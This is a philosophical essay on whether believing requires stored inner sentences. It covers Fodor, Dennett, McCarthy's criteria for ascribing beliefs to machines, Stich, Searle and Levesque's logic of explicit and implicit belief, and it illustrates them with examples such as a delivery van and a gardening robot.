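The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes arguments of this kind as inferences to the best explanation. They can make it likely that human thoughts have parts, but they cannot show that a believer without sentences is impossible. A thought can also have parts without being a sentence. A map has parts whose arrangement matters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the negation of a map is not a map, and that maps have no obvious way to express "or" and "if". This is a good reason to think that someone who believes a concert will go ahead only if one of two singers recovers has more in mind than a map, but it is no reason to think the same of a creature whose beliefs are all about where things are.

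Productivity also concerns the thoughts a person can have, as distinct from the beliefs a person has stored. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, accepts that sentences are a plausible format for what he calls judgments, the particular thoughts that occur to us one at a time. If it occurs to you that our mothers bore us, you know whether you are thinking of birth or boredom, so the thought has a grammatical structure and is not just a string of words. A finite mechanism with a grammar could produce any of an unlimited number of judgments when needed. But a grammar saves no space if beliefs have to be stored as sentences, because each one still has to be written somewhere. So the productivity argument is strongest for thoughts as they occur and does little to show that beliefs are stored sentences.

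### McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy had designed a program that would act on stored sentences, but unlike Fodor, he didn't think belief required them. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) writes `B(s, p)` for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The person describing the machine chooses the language L of these sentences for convenience, and McCarthy doesn't assume that the machine stores any of them. We can therefore list a dog's beliefs in English, or an English speaker's beliefs in French. McCarthy explicitly included dogs, corporations and operating systems among the things whose beliefs could be described this way.

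Since the machine's memory doesn't have to contain the listed sentences, something else must separate good lists from bad ones. McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula that picks out the beliefs of any machine in any world. He proposed a second-order definition instead, which is a set of conditions for judging a whole way of ascribing beliefs. These are his conditions, in simplified form:

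- **Obvious consequences.** The beliefs should include enough of what obviously follows from them.
- **Reasonable change.** New beliefs should come from old ones by logical or plausible steps, or from observation or messages, and the whole set should not change too quickly.
- **Consistency.** The beliefs should contradict one another as little as possible, though McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
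- **Rational action.** If some of the beliefs state goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them.
- **Communication.** What the machine asserts should be among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- **Economy.** Of two ascriptions that explain the behaviour and the internal changes equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This is why we ascribe none to a stone.

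McCarthy added that we will sometimes want to include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston. If several ascriptions are reasonably good, the machine believes only the sentences that all of them include. He compared the procedure to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two different solutions to a message of appreciable length.

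McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes at most one of three beliefs at a time, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat has a different physical state for each belief but contains no sentences. No part of it stands for the room or for being cold. As McCarthy put it, the internal structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

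Time-sharing systems, which divide one computer among many users, show why McCarthy thought it worthwhile to ascribe beliefs to programs. When a system doesn't run someone's program, an engineer might suppose the system believes that the user has just had a turn or that the user's quota has run out. The engineer can often test these guesses with little understanding of how the system works inside. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs was useful even when we have a program's full listing, because its present state may be hard to observe and simulating it may take too long.

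He also considered a program like the Advice Taker. He hoped that his criteria would support ascribing to it the beliefs its designers had explicitly stored, and wrote that it would be somewhat embarrassing if they supported an entirely different set equally well. In this scheme a believer doesn't need stored sentences, but when a program has them, they can be used to test the criteria, since a good definition of belief should ascribe the beliefs they express.

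A defender of Fodor can reply that McCarthy explained when it is reasonable to say that a machine believes something, but not what believing is. McCarthy's reasons are open to this reply because he called them epistemological, meaning that they come from the limits on what we can find out and calculate. People could recognise water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Fodor thought that psychology might likewise discover what beliefs are, even though we already ascribe them to our friends without looking inside their heads. Answering him requires finding a believer that has no stored sentences.

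### The queen and the zebras

Dennett offered such a case in a review of Fodor's 1975 book, reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess program had complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett found the remark useful and predictive, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other matters.

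How strongly the example counts against Fodor depends on whether the designer's remark was literally true. One could treat the remark as merely a useful way to describe the program, like the comment about the chess program in Brachman and Levesque's textbook. If having the tendency isn't enough for a program to believe something, the example isn't evidence against Fodor's theory.

Dennett's other objection avoids this difficulty because it concerns people, and nobody in this debate doubts that people have beliefs. You have believed for years that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but the idea had probably never occurred to you until now. You weren't born believing it, and Dennett thought it implausible that you had considered it as a child, even unconsciously, or had worked it out from other things you knew.

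People have far too many beliefs like this to write down. Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and perhaps a million for very great intelligence. Dennett replied that anyone who knows that salt is sodium chloride also knows that it isn't sugar, that it isn't green, that it is good on eggs, that tweed coats are not made of it and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. He could think of more than a thousand such facts about salt alone, and the facts of arithmetic are endless. If every belief needed its own inscription, the inscriptions would not fit in the brain.

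### Deriving beliefs from a stored core

The natural reply is that the brain stores a limited core of sentences and derives the rest from them. You believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats because you have stored, say, that overcoats are clothes and that wild animals don't wear clothes, and you could draw the conclusion if someone raised the subject. Fodor suggested that these unstored beliefs are the ones that follow from our actual thoughts by principles of inference we accept. It is hard to say where such beliefs stop, since a theorem nobody has yet proved may also follow from what we believe. Logicians meet the same problem when they define implicit belief.

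Dennett argued that the mechanism that derives new beliefs from the core needs information about which stored sentences to fetch and what follows from them. If it stores this information as more sentences, it needs another mechanism to fetch and apply those, and so on without end. He took the argument from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking for one more premise before he will accept the conclusion. Dennett concluded that the brain must hold at least some of its information in a form other than sentences.

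Fodor agreed. He said that a computer whose principles of operation were only written down would do nothing when turned on, like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. McCarthy wanted to write the Advice Taker's heuristics as sentences, but its deduction routine had to be a program. The regress therefore rules out a mind made only of sentences. It is compatible with the claim that all of a believer's beliefs are either stored sentences or consequences of them, provided that the ability to draw the consequences is built in.

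The chess program is a harder test of that claim. Dennett did not describe its workings, but suppose that it looks a few moves ahead and gives each position a score that depends partly on how many squares its pieces attack. A queen attacks few squares from behind its own pawns and many from the middle of the board, so bringing it out early raises the score. The program stores positions and their scores, and "I should get my queen out early" does not follow from these in the way that the sentence about zebras follows from those about clothes and wild animals. A person who studied the program could work out that it will tend to bring its queen out early, but only by using a description of the scoring routine as a premise, and the program runs the routine without having such a description.

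The stored-core reply therefore explains the zebra example but not the queen example. Fodor answered the chess example differently, by distinguishing the representations a mind works on from the rules by which it works on them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The program must explicitly represent the positions, because it computes over them. It would need to represent a rule about the queen only if it consulted that rule as one of its steps, and it never does. In the same way, people can reason by modus ponens without having a sentence in their heads that states it.

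This protects the theory by narrowing it. The claim that a belief requires a matching inner sentence now covers only the core cases, in which the belief plays an active part in a mental process. Fodor's slogan for it was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He defended the restriction by returning to chemistry. Chemists can identify water with H2O despite the impurities in the Charles River, because chemistry can explain why pure samples are the basic case. But with this restriction, he no longer claimed that everything we ordinarily call belief requires a stored sentence. The restriction applies similarly to the mortality program. It has to store "Socrates is mortal" if it reasons from that fact, but the general rule can stay in the procedure, and Fodor's theory leaves open whether we should call the rule a belief.

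### Do beliefs that cause action need sentences?

Fodor and Dennett still disagree about beliefs that do cause something. The remark about the queen seems to explain the program's moves, and Fodor has to say that the real causes are the positions the program represents and the way it scores them. He gets some support from what happens if an engineer tries to remove the belief. Giving less weight to the number of attacked squares would keep the queen at home, but it would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks. In the Prolog colour program, by contrast, the engineer can delete the statement that snow is white without changing the others.

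Dennett challenges the idea of stored sentences with the example of someone watching a shell game, in which a swindler shuffles three shells with a pea under one of them. The watcher has a belief at every moment about where the pea is, and will bet on it. It seems unlikely that the brain writes and erases a series of sentences such as "now it's left, now it's centre". The belief plainly causes the bet, so some inner state must keep track of the pea, but that state could merely indicate one of three places, without the grammar of a sentence. The example is better evidence against inner sentences than against inner representations in general.

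Dennett also argued that belief does not depend on any particular inner format. Suppose that psychologists discover every computation in the mind of a woman, Mary, and engineers build a robot, Ruth, that carries out the same ones. If Mary believes that p, so does Ruth. The engineers then build Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but uses a different notation and different computations. Sally may take longer to answer or make different mistakes, but ascribing Mary's beliefs to her predicts her behavior just as well. Dennett concluded that Sally has those beliefs too, so believing something does not depend on the inner formulas that distinguish her from Ruth.

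The weak point in Dennett's argument is the step from equal predictions to equal beliefs. The two Prolog colour programs give the same answers to the same questions, so by this reasoning either both believe that snow is white or neither does. Smith's hypothesis, however, applies only to the program with the list of statements. Anyone who thinks that belief depends partly on how the answers are produced will reject Dennett's step, while anyone who thinks that the only purpose of ascribing beliefs is to predict and explain actions will accept it. The story of Mary and the robots makes this disagreement clear but cannot settle it.

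Eric Schwitzgebel has revived the case against stored representations without reducing belief to outward behaviour. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as such a believer typically does, which includes going to the fridge when one wants a beer and feeling surprised if there is none. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he objects that accepting the representational theory means committing to too much about how the mind works. One problem he raises is how to say exactly which representations are at work in a given action. When you get up to fetch a beer, the active one could be that there is beer in the fridge, that there is still some beer in the fridge, or that the fridge in the kitchen has beer in it. A theory on which specific inner sentences cause actions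 has to say which it is, whereas a dispositional account doesn't.

*Against dispositionalism* is a reply to his earlier work. It treats beliefs as relations to structured mental representations, and relies on cognitive science for generalisations about how people acquire, store and change them. On this approach, the inner structures must be justified by the findings they explain, as genes were. That standard is sensible, but meeting it would show only that the minds studied contain stored sentences. It would not follow that a creature with the same dispositions but a different inner organisation had no beliefs.

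Fodor's argument survives mainly as an account of how beliefs could cause the right actions. A single stored item such as `at(car, home)` can help to produce a plan for reaching the airport, answer a question about the car and combine with a fact the program learns tomorrow, and each of these effects fits what the item means. It is hard to see how a system could be this flexible without some reusable inner structure, and stored sentences are the clearest example anyone has built. But a system without stored sentences can still meet McCarthy's criteria, and even Fodor exempted beliefs that take no active part in thinking. So explicit storage may explain how some believers act on their beliefs without being necessary for having beliefs.

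Dennett himself thought Fodor's theory was worth pursuing. In his review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) compared it to the idea that Mendel's genes are expressions in a language written in DNA. Biologists learned a great deal by taking that idea at face value, even if the molecular details later turned out to be too untidy for the simple version. He recommended trying inner sentences first, as the boldest and simplest theory, with the option of retreating to an instrumental view of belief if the details failed to match.

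## Philosophical argument: is storing a sentence enough for believing it?

Storing a sentence might be enough for believing it in some cases, even if belief doesn't require stored sentences. It isn't enough in every case, since a printed guidebook can contain the sentence "the bridge is closed" and nobody thinks the guidebook believes it. It is harder to say what the guidebook lacks, but one way to find out is to compare it with systems that do progressively more with the same sentence.

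### From a guidebook to a delivery van

McCarthy was willing to credit books with something like knowledge. In his 1979 paper, he considered a trip-planning program that would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers to find out about flights. It would also need some way of treating the information in books, "perhaps by ascribing to them a passive form of knowledge". The planner could then list a guidebook among the places where it can find an answer. But by McCarthy's criteria for belief, the guidebook has no beliefs, because it has no behaviour to account for. A reader also has to tell whether a printed sentence is a statement or a line of dialogue in a novel, because nothing in the ink distinguishes them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that Otto, a man with a failing memory, has beliefs stored in his notebook, but they credit those beliefs to Otto and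 not to the notebook.

A database that returns the sentence in answer to a question about the bridge does a little more, because the stored words now cause the answer. AI researchers often call such entries the system's beliefs, a usage that Hadley's *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI* describes as casual. But the database has only retrieved the sentence. Asked whether a lorry can cross the bridge, it finds no matching entry and returns nothing. If somebody adds the entry "the bridge is open", it will return both sentences. Saying that the database believes the bridge is closed tells us no more than saying that it contains that sentence, and is more likely to mislead.

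Suppose the program also has an inference engine and two more sentences: that no vehicle can cross a closed bridge, and that the short road from the depot to the hospital crosses this bridge. It can then derive that no vehicle can take the short road, which nobody told it. Saying that the program "believes" its sentences is now more useful, because it lets us predict its answers to questions the programmer did not foresee. But a program can also draw consequences from a sentence it does not accept. Green's QA3 did this whenever it assumed the opposite of what it was trying to prove.

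In the final case, the program directs a delivery van, with the goal of getting it to the hospital. Because its memory contains the sentence about the bridge, it sends the van by the ring road. An engineer can check that the sentence causes this choice by deleting it and watching the van take the short road. The program now acts like a driver who thinks the bridge is closed, and if the sentence is false, the van makes an unnecessary detour, just as the driver would. McCarthy called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this conveys the same information as it would about a person, and in this case it conveys very nearly the same information.

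Rerouting alone would not have been enough for belief. A relay that switches on a detour sign whenever it receives the words "the bridge is closed" also diverts traffic because of a sentence, but it can do nothing else with the sentence, while the van's program can use it in a plan, an answer or a later inference.

### The belief box

The van's program treats its sentence as a description of how things are, but a program can also use the same words to express a goal. The Advice Taker has both `at(I, desk)` and `want(at(I, airport))` among its premises. The second contains `at(I, airport)`, the expression that would record the man's arrival, but if the program took that expression as true, there would be no reason to go anywhere. Similarly, a road crew's program might store `want(closed(bridge))` and send out workers with barriers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*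 divides attitudes into the belief-like and the desire-like, and philosophers explain the division by direction of fit. We should change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas we try to change the world to match a desire.

The word `want` makes this difference only because it appears in the action rule, which starts the program on a plan for getting what it wants. In 1979 McCarthy suggested writing goals instead as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". That would work equally well, as long as some procedure acts on sentences of that form. This is why Fodor's "belief box" has to stand for a role rather than a region of memory.

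Fodor said little about exactly what the role is, but Pautz, in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, finds a partial answer in a book that Fodor wrote with Ernest Lepore. On this account, inner sentences count as beliefs and desires if they typically combine to cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. For example, a chimp that puts a stick down a hole to get termites has a belief sentence meaning that the stick will get it termites and a desire sentence meaning that it will have termites, and together they cause its arm to move. The van's program also meets this condition.

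Hadley reaches a similar test starting from AI. On what he calls the syntactic theory, an agent believes exactly the sentences in its belief base. This looks circular unless we say what makes a store of sentences a belief base. He suggests that the agent must be willing to use the sentences as premises when it plans its actions, unless it has a motive for concealing them.

Pautz thinks that no test of this kind can save Fodor's theory. He imagines an early human without language. Scientists give this subject cheese for pressing a button when two colour chips look different, and an electric shock for pressing it when they look the same. On Fodor's theory, the subject has inner sentences meaning that the colours differ and that pressing when they differ brings cheese. On one trial, a fault replaces these with sentences meaning that the colours are the same and that pressing when they are the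 same brings cheese. The errors cancel out, so the subject still presses the button. Pautz stipulates that the subject's experiences stay the same, as does what the subject would do in any other circumstances. The faulty sentences still combine to cause a suitable action, so the test implies that the subject, while looking at a red chip and a green chip, believes that they match.

Requiring beliefs to fit the evidence of the senses would tighten the test, but it would imply that the subject briefly has no belief about the colours, which is hardly more plausible. It would also rule out beliefs that real people hold against their evidence.

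This objection works against Fodor because he held that an inner sentence keeps its meaning when its use temporarily changes. Without that assumption, one can say that the substituted sentence now means that the colours differ, although it then becomes harder to explain how anyone ever misapplies a word. Also, if a program uses its sentences in many ways, errors will seldom cancel out in all of them. If the van's program stored "the bridge is open" and "no vehicle can cross an open bridge", the van would still take the ring road, but a customer who asked about the bridge would get the wrong answer.

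### Sentences marked "out"

A sentence can also stay in memory after the program has stopped relying on it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle devised the principles of a system that works this way in 1976. He published it in 1979 as a truth maintenance system and called it a reason maintenance system from 1980. The system represents each item by a node, which it labels "in" or "out" of the current state. It also records reasons for each node, mostly of the form "A without B gives c". Such a reason supports c when all the nodes in A are in and all the nodes in B are out, and c is in if at least one reason supports it.

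Let c be "the short road is usable". Its reason could be that the short road leads to the hospital and "the bridge is closed" is labeled "out". Until somebody reports a closure, that condition holds and the short road counts as usable. When a report arrives, the system labels "the bridge is closed" as "in", and labels c and anything that depended only on c as "out", without erasing anything. Once the bridge reopens and the report no longer holds, the labels change back, and the program doesn't have to derive everything again. The sentence "the bridge is closed" was in memory throughout, but the program relied on it only while it was labeled "in".

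"Out" means that the system has no accepted reason for the item, not that the item is false. "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is not closed" have separate nodes, and if both are out, the program accepts neither statement.

Reasons of this form would also let the Advice Taker withdraw a conclusion when a user tells it that the car has no fuel. In Doyle's system, the conclusion that the man can drive could depend on the presence of "the man is at the car" and the absence of "the car has no fuel". But the method handles only exceptions listed in the reasons, so someone or something still has to think of the fuel.

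The label "in" shows that an item is currently in force, and the rest of the program determines whether it is in force as a belief. Doyle granted that it is often convenient to think of the items as beliefs and the derivations as arguments, but his method applies to all sorts of mental structures. A node can stand for a desire, a rule or a procedure, and the system computes its label in the same way.

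### The Tortoise's extra premises

The labels change because a procedure reads the reasons and applies them. A designer might hope to replace this procedure with more stored sentences, so that nothing but sentences remained. Dennett's regress argument rules this out, and the dialogue he took it from makes it easier to see what would be missing. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, had Achilles write three sentences from Euclid in his notebook:

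- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further sentence, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees as soon as C is in the notebook. But it can accept A, B and C and still doubt whether Z follows from them, so Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can then doubt whether Z follows from A, B, C and D, so Achilles needs E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

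The conclusion, Z, was in the notebook from the start, but the Tortoise did not accept it, and writing down more premises did not make the Tortoise infer it. Achilles needed the Tortoise to infer Z from the premises, and adding another premise cannot replace that inference. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, says that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction with the same title as the dialogue, report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers now treat the dialogue as a classic.

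In a machine, a running procedure draws the inference. A designer can write a rule of inference down as data, but then another procedure has to apply it. Smith took this approach about as far as it can go in 3-LISP, which contains a description, in its own structures, of how it runs programs. He defined the language as an infinite tower of processes, each running the one below it, but he implemented it as a finite program in MACLISP, an existing dialect of Lisp, so ordinary code still runs it. Storing sentences, however many, is therefore not enough for belief.

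### States that other beliefs cannot reach

An engine can also contain information of its own that helps produce a person's beliefs but that the person does not believe. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called the states that hold such information subdoxastic. For example, English speakers can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but most cannot state the rules that separate them. Stich doubted that speakers store grammar rule by rule, but he assumed it for the sake of argument. Even then, he claimed, it is intuitively obvious that the stored rules are not beliefs.

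To explain this intuition, Stich compared a speaker whose brain merely stores a grammatical rule with a linguist who believes it. Suppose both also believe that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist can conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker cannot, even though the stored rule helps to produce the speaker's judgments about sentences every day. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, with suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. A subdoxastic state, such as the speaker's stored rule, can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

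Stich also drew on vision experiments. Bela Julesz showed each of a subject's eyes a random pattern of black and white dots. When the patterns were identical, the subject saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, the subject saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must register the shift, but people cannot report it or reason from it. They believe only that some dots look nearer.

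In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were almost identical, except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the girl in the retouched photograph more attractive, but generally could not say how the pictures differed. This case helps to separate two marks of belief that Stich proposed, conscious access and inferential integration. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, so lack of access is a weak reason for denying that they already believed the pupils were larger. The better reason is that they could not combine this information with the rest of what they knew. For example, a man who also thought the earlobes were larger in the retouched picture would not have concluded that several features were larger in it.

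Isolation of this kind is easy to build into a machine. Suppose the van's route planner has its own copy of "the bridge is closed", which the part that writes to customers cannot read. The van takes the ring road, but the customer receives a message saying the van will cross the bridge at three. We could say that the planner treats the bridge as closed, but it would be misleading to say without qualification that the system believes the bridge is closed.

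Gilbert Harman would have counted many more states as beliefs. He argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that perceivers use this stimulation as they use beliefs in inference, which is some reason to call it belief. Stich agreed that inference may well extend that far but denied that only beliefs can take part in it. He insisted that the dispute was about more than words, because if integrated and isolated states really do behave differently, psychologists who called both beliefs would have to invent a new term for the integrated ones.

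McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs by Stich's criterion. McCarthy himself noted that it does no reasoning and has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. He wanted a brief and useful way to describe a machine's state, and even an isolated state can be described that way. Stich wanted to pick out the states that work as human beliefs do, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a program literally believes something.

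### Does use give a sentence meaning?

A critic can accept all this and still deny that the van's program believes anything about a bridge. A warehouse system could have the same sentences and rules, but use "bridge" to label a conveyor and "van" to label a trolley. Given the same inputs, it would run identically, so what happens inside the van's program cannot fully explain why its sentence is about the bridge.

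Hadley treats understanding a sentence as a precondition of believing it. An agent cannot act on the truth of a sentence unless it can work out what that truth would mean for its own experience, and this seems to require some ability to interpret the words. He suggests that most AI work on belief avoids the question of interpretation, partly because the builders expect people to do the interpreting. This is fine for a tool, but an account that depends on human understanding cannot explain belief in general. Hadley leaves the problem open and refers readers to John Searle's 1980 paper.

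In that paper Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running such a program would understand no more than he did. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, but Searle thought the camera signals would only give him more symbols to manipulate. Stevan Harnad, who later named the problem of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem, was more sympathetic to the robot. He proposed that symbols get their meaning partly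 from a system's ability to pick out the things they stand for.

The robot reply helps with the van. If a sensor on the bridge adds the sentence when the barrier comes down and removes it when the barrier goes up, the sentence depends on that particular bridge whether or not anyone reads it. The warehouse system has no such link. If a dispatcher types the sentence in, it is connected to the bridge only through the dispatcher's understanding. This alone can't rule out belief, since people also rely on others for much of what they believe about distant bridges. But unlike the program, people know from experience what a bridge is.

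McCarthy replied differently, by ascribing mental qualities one at a time. He thought a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", and he refused in advance to answer objections of the form "Unless it *also* does X". This is a sensible policy for describing machines, but Searle can accept that the description is useful and still ask whether the thermostat's state means anything apart from our describing it. Smith argued in his dissertation that we need to analyse independently what a symbol stands for and what behaviour it produces before relating the two. On that approach, a complete account of how a program uses a sentence can still leave the sentence's meaning unexplained.

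### Conditions on use

The conditions below concern only use, and a system can meet each of them to varying degrees. People do not meet them perfectly either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say, like those behind their other behaviour, respond to evidence and connect with other states only imperfectly. A system can also meet a condition without showing it. McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help with the repair. Researchers have since proposed comparable measures for neural networks, which may have no stored sentence to inspect.

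- The system takes the sentence as true. It should handle the sentence differently from the same words in a goal, a supposition or an entry marked "out".
- It combines the sentence with its other beliefs. If someone tells the van's program that the fire station is also across the bridge, it should conclude that fire engines will need another route.
- It revises the sentence on evidence. When a reliable driver reports that the bridge has reopened, the program should stop relying on the sentence and on whatever it had derived from it.
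- The sentence guides its actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this role in producing intentional action as what people commonly take to unify beliefs. If an engineer changes the sentence, the van's route should change wherever the bridge matters to reaching its goal.

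## Proofs about what a knowledge base believes

Conditions on use can be met to different degrees, which makes them hard to calculate with. Logicians who study belief instead start with an exact definition and prove what an agent that fits it must believe. Their results matter for any program with a knowledge base, because the base implies many sentences it does not contain, and it is not obvious which of these the program believes.

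Suppose a gardening robot finds the lawn wet and stores the sentence "it is raining or the sprinkler is on". The sprinkler's controller then sends it a message, and it stores "the sprinkler is off". Nobody has told it that it is raining. Whether it believes that it is raining depends on the definition of belief.

### Truth in every possible world

The standard definition of belief goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. An agent with limited information cannot tell which world is the real one, so the definition gives it the set of worlds that fit its information. The agent believes a sentence if the sentence is true in all of them. The robot's set includes worlds with a full moon and worlds without one, so it has no belief about whether the moon is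 full. But in every world in the set, the sprinkler is off and either the rain or the sprinkler made the lawn wet. It is therefore raining in all of them, so the robot believes that it is raining.

By the same reasoning, the agent believes everything its beliefs logically imply, however hard it is to derive. The agent's beliefs are true in every world of its set. Anything they imply is also true in all those worlds, so the agent believes it too. This property is called logical omniscience. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give the example of chess. The rules settle whether White has a winning strategy, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer.

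Three consequences are especially awkward:

- **Every valid sentence.** The agent believes everything that logic alone makes true, even if the shortest proof runs to a thousand pages.
- **Equivalent sentences together.** "It is raining" is true in exactly the same worlds as "it is raining, and the moon is either full or not full", so nobody can believe one without the other.
- **Everything, after one contradiction.** No world makes both a sentence and its negation true. An agent that believes both has an empty set of worlds, and any sentence at all is trivially true in every member of an empty set.

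The last of these would be a serious fault in a database. In another example from Fagin and colleagues, one person enters that Alice graduated in 1986 and another enters 1987. If the database also has a rule that nobody has two graduation years, it can derive any figure for Bob's salary by ordinary logic.

Logical omniscience is harmless in some uses. Designers who describe the parts of a computer network as knowing things, much as McCarthy described time-sharing systems, don't expect the parts to calculate what they know or answer questions about it. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) reports that Hintikka mentioned another way to avoid the problem, which is to read his operator as representing what follows from an agent's knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. He did not favour this reading, but it leaves room for a separate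 account of what the agent actually believes.

### Levesque's situations

Hector Levesque, who later co-wrote the textbook with the two colour programs, took up that reading in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). He complained that nobody had adequately characterised the kind of belief behind terms such as "knowledge base". His logic has two operators, B for explicit belief, which is what the agent actively holds to be true, and L for implicit belief, which is whatever follows from that. Dennett's belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats would be implicit.

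The logic replaces worlds with situations. A situation may support the truth of a simple sentence, support its falsity, do neither, or do both. It supports "not p" if it supports the falsity of p, "p and q" if it supports both parts, and "p or q" if it supports at least one. "p implies q" is shorthand for "not p, or q". An agent has a set of situations, and Bp holds if they all support p.

Implicit belief is still defined using ordinary possible worlds. Lp holds if p is true in every possible world compatible with some situation in the agent's set. A compatible world makes true everything the situation supports and gives a truth value to everything it leaves open. An incoherent situation, which supports both a sentence and its negation, has no compatible worlds, so it has no effect on L.

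Now let p be "it is raining" and q "the path is slippery". To show that an agent can believe p and "p implies q" without believing q, it is enough to construct one such agent. Give it two situations:

| Situation | What it supports | p | p implies q | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | p, q | Supported | Supported, because of q | Supported |
| Incoherent | p, not p | Supported | Supported, because of "not p" | Not supported |

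Both situations support p and "p implies q", so the agent explicitly believes these sentences. Only one situation supports q, so the agent does not explicitly believe q. It implicitly believes q, however, because the only compatible worlds come from the coherent situation, and q is true in all of them.

Similar constructions block the three awkward consequences. A situation that supports neither "the moon is full" nor its negation does not support "the moon is full or not full", so the agent need not believe that valid sentence. If the same situation supports "it is raining", it supports only one of the two equivalent sentences about rain. An incoherent situation can support both graduation years for Alice without supporting any claim about Bob's salary.

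The construction is an odd description of people. Fagin and colleagues suggest that an incoherent state might represent several people having provided conflicting information. But somebody who fails to conclude that the path is slippery has usually just not thought about it, and does not suspect that it might be both raining and not raining. Yet the logic commits the agent to such a belief. Any situation that supports p and "p implies q" supports either q or both p and "not p", so the agent must explicitly believe "the path is slippery, or it is both raining and not raining". The logic correctly allows the agent not to believe q, but it explains this by a contradiction when the real cause is a lack of time or attention.

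### What the robot can work out in time

Levesque proved that a system that explicitly believes α must also explicitly believe β exactly when α entails β in relevance logic, in which a contradiction does not imply unrelated sentences. Anyone who tells a system some facts can therefore say which other explicit beliefs it must have.

He also proved a result about computing time for sentences in conjunctive normal form, which are lists of clauses joined by "and". A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a simple sentence or its negation. The robot's two stored sentences already have this form. If the knowledge base has length m and the question has length n, an algorithm can decide in O(mn) time whether believing the base brings explicit belief in the answer, so the time grows at most in proportion to m times n. Deciding whether the base logically implies the answer is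 co-NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. For 50 simple sentences, there are about a quadrillion combinations of true and false.

Fagin and colleagues' proof for a closely related logic shows why less computation is needed. The base entails the question if and only if every clause of the question contains all the literals of some stored clause. When a clause of the question contains a stored clause, any situation that supports the stored clause also supports the clause of the question. If some clause of the question contains no stored clause, then each stored clause has at least one literal outside it. The situation that supports every literal except the ones in that clause therefore supports the whole base but not the question. So a program only has to compare clauses, without searching through combinations.

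Suppose the robot needs to know whether it is raining before it starts to mow. "It is raining" is a clause with a single literal, so the only clause it could contain is itself. On Levesque's definition, the robot therefore explicitly believes that it is raining only if its base contains that literal as a clause by itself. The base contains "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "the sprinkler is off", so the robot does not explicitly believe that it is raining. The situation that shows this supports "it is not raining", "the sprinkler is on" and "the sprinkler is off".

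For simple factual questions, checking explicit belief in this sense is close to a database lookup. It is fast, since a base of a million literals takes about a million comparisons. Every "yes" is also sound, because anything that follows in the weaker logic follows in ordinary logic too. A "no" means only that rain doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs in the weaker logic, though ordinary logic would derive it in two steps. The robot could use a sensor or spend longer on the problem, but it shouldn't conclude that its information doesn't settle whether it is raining.

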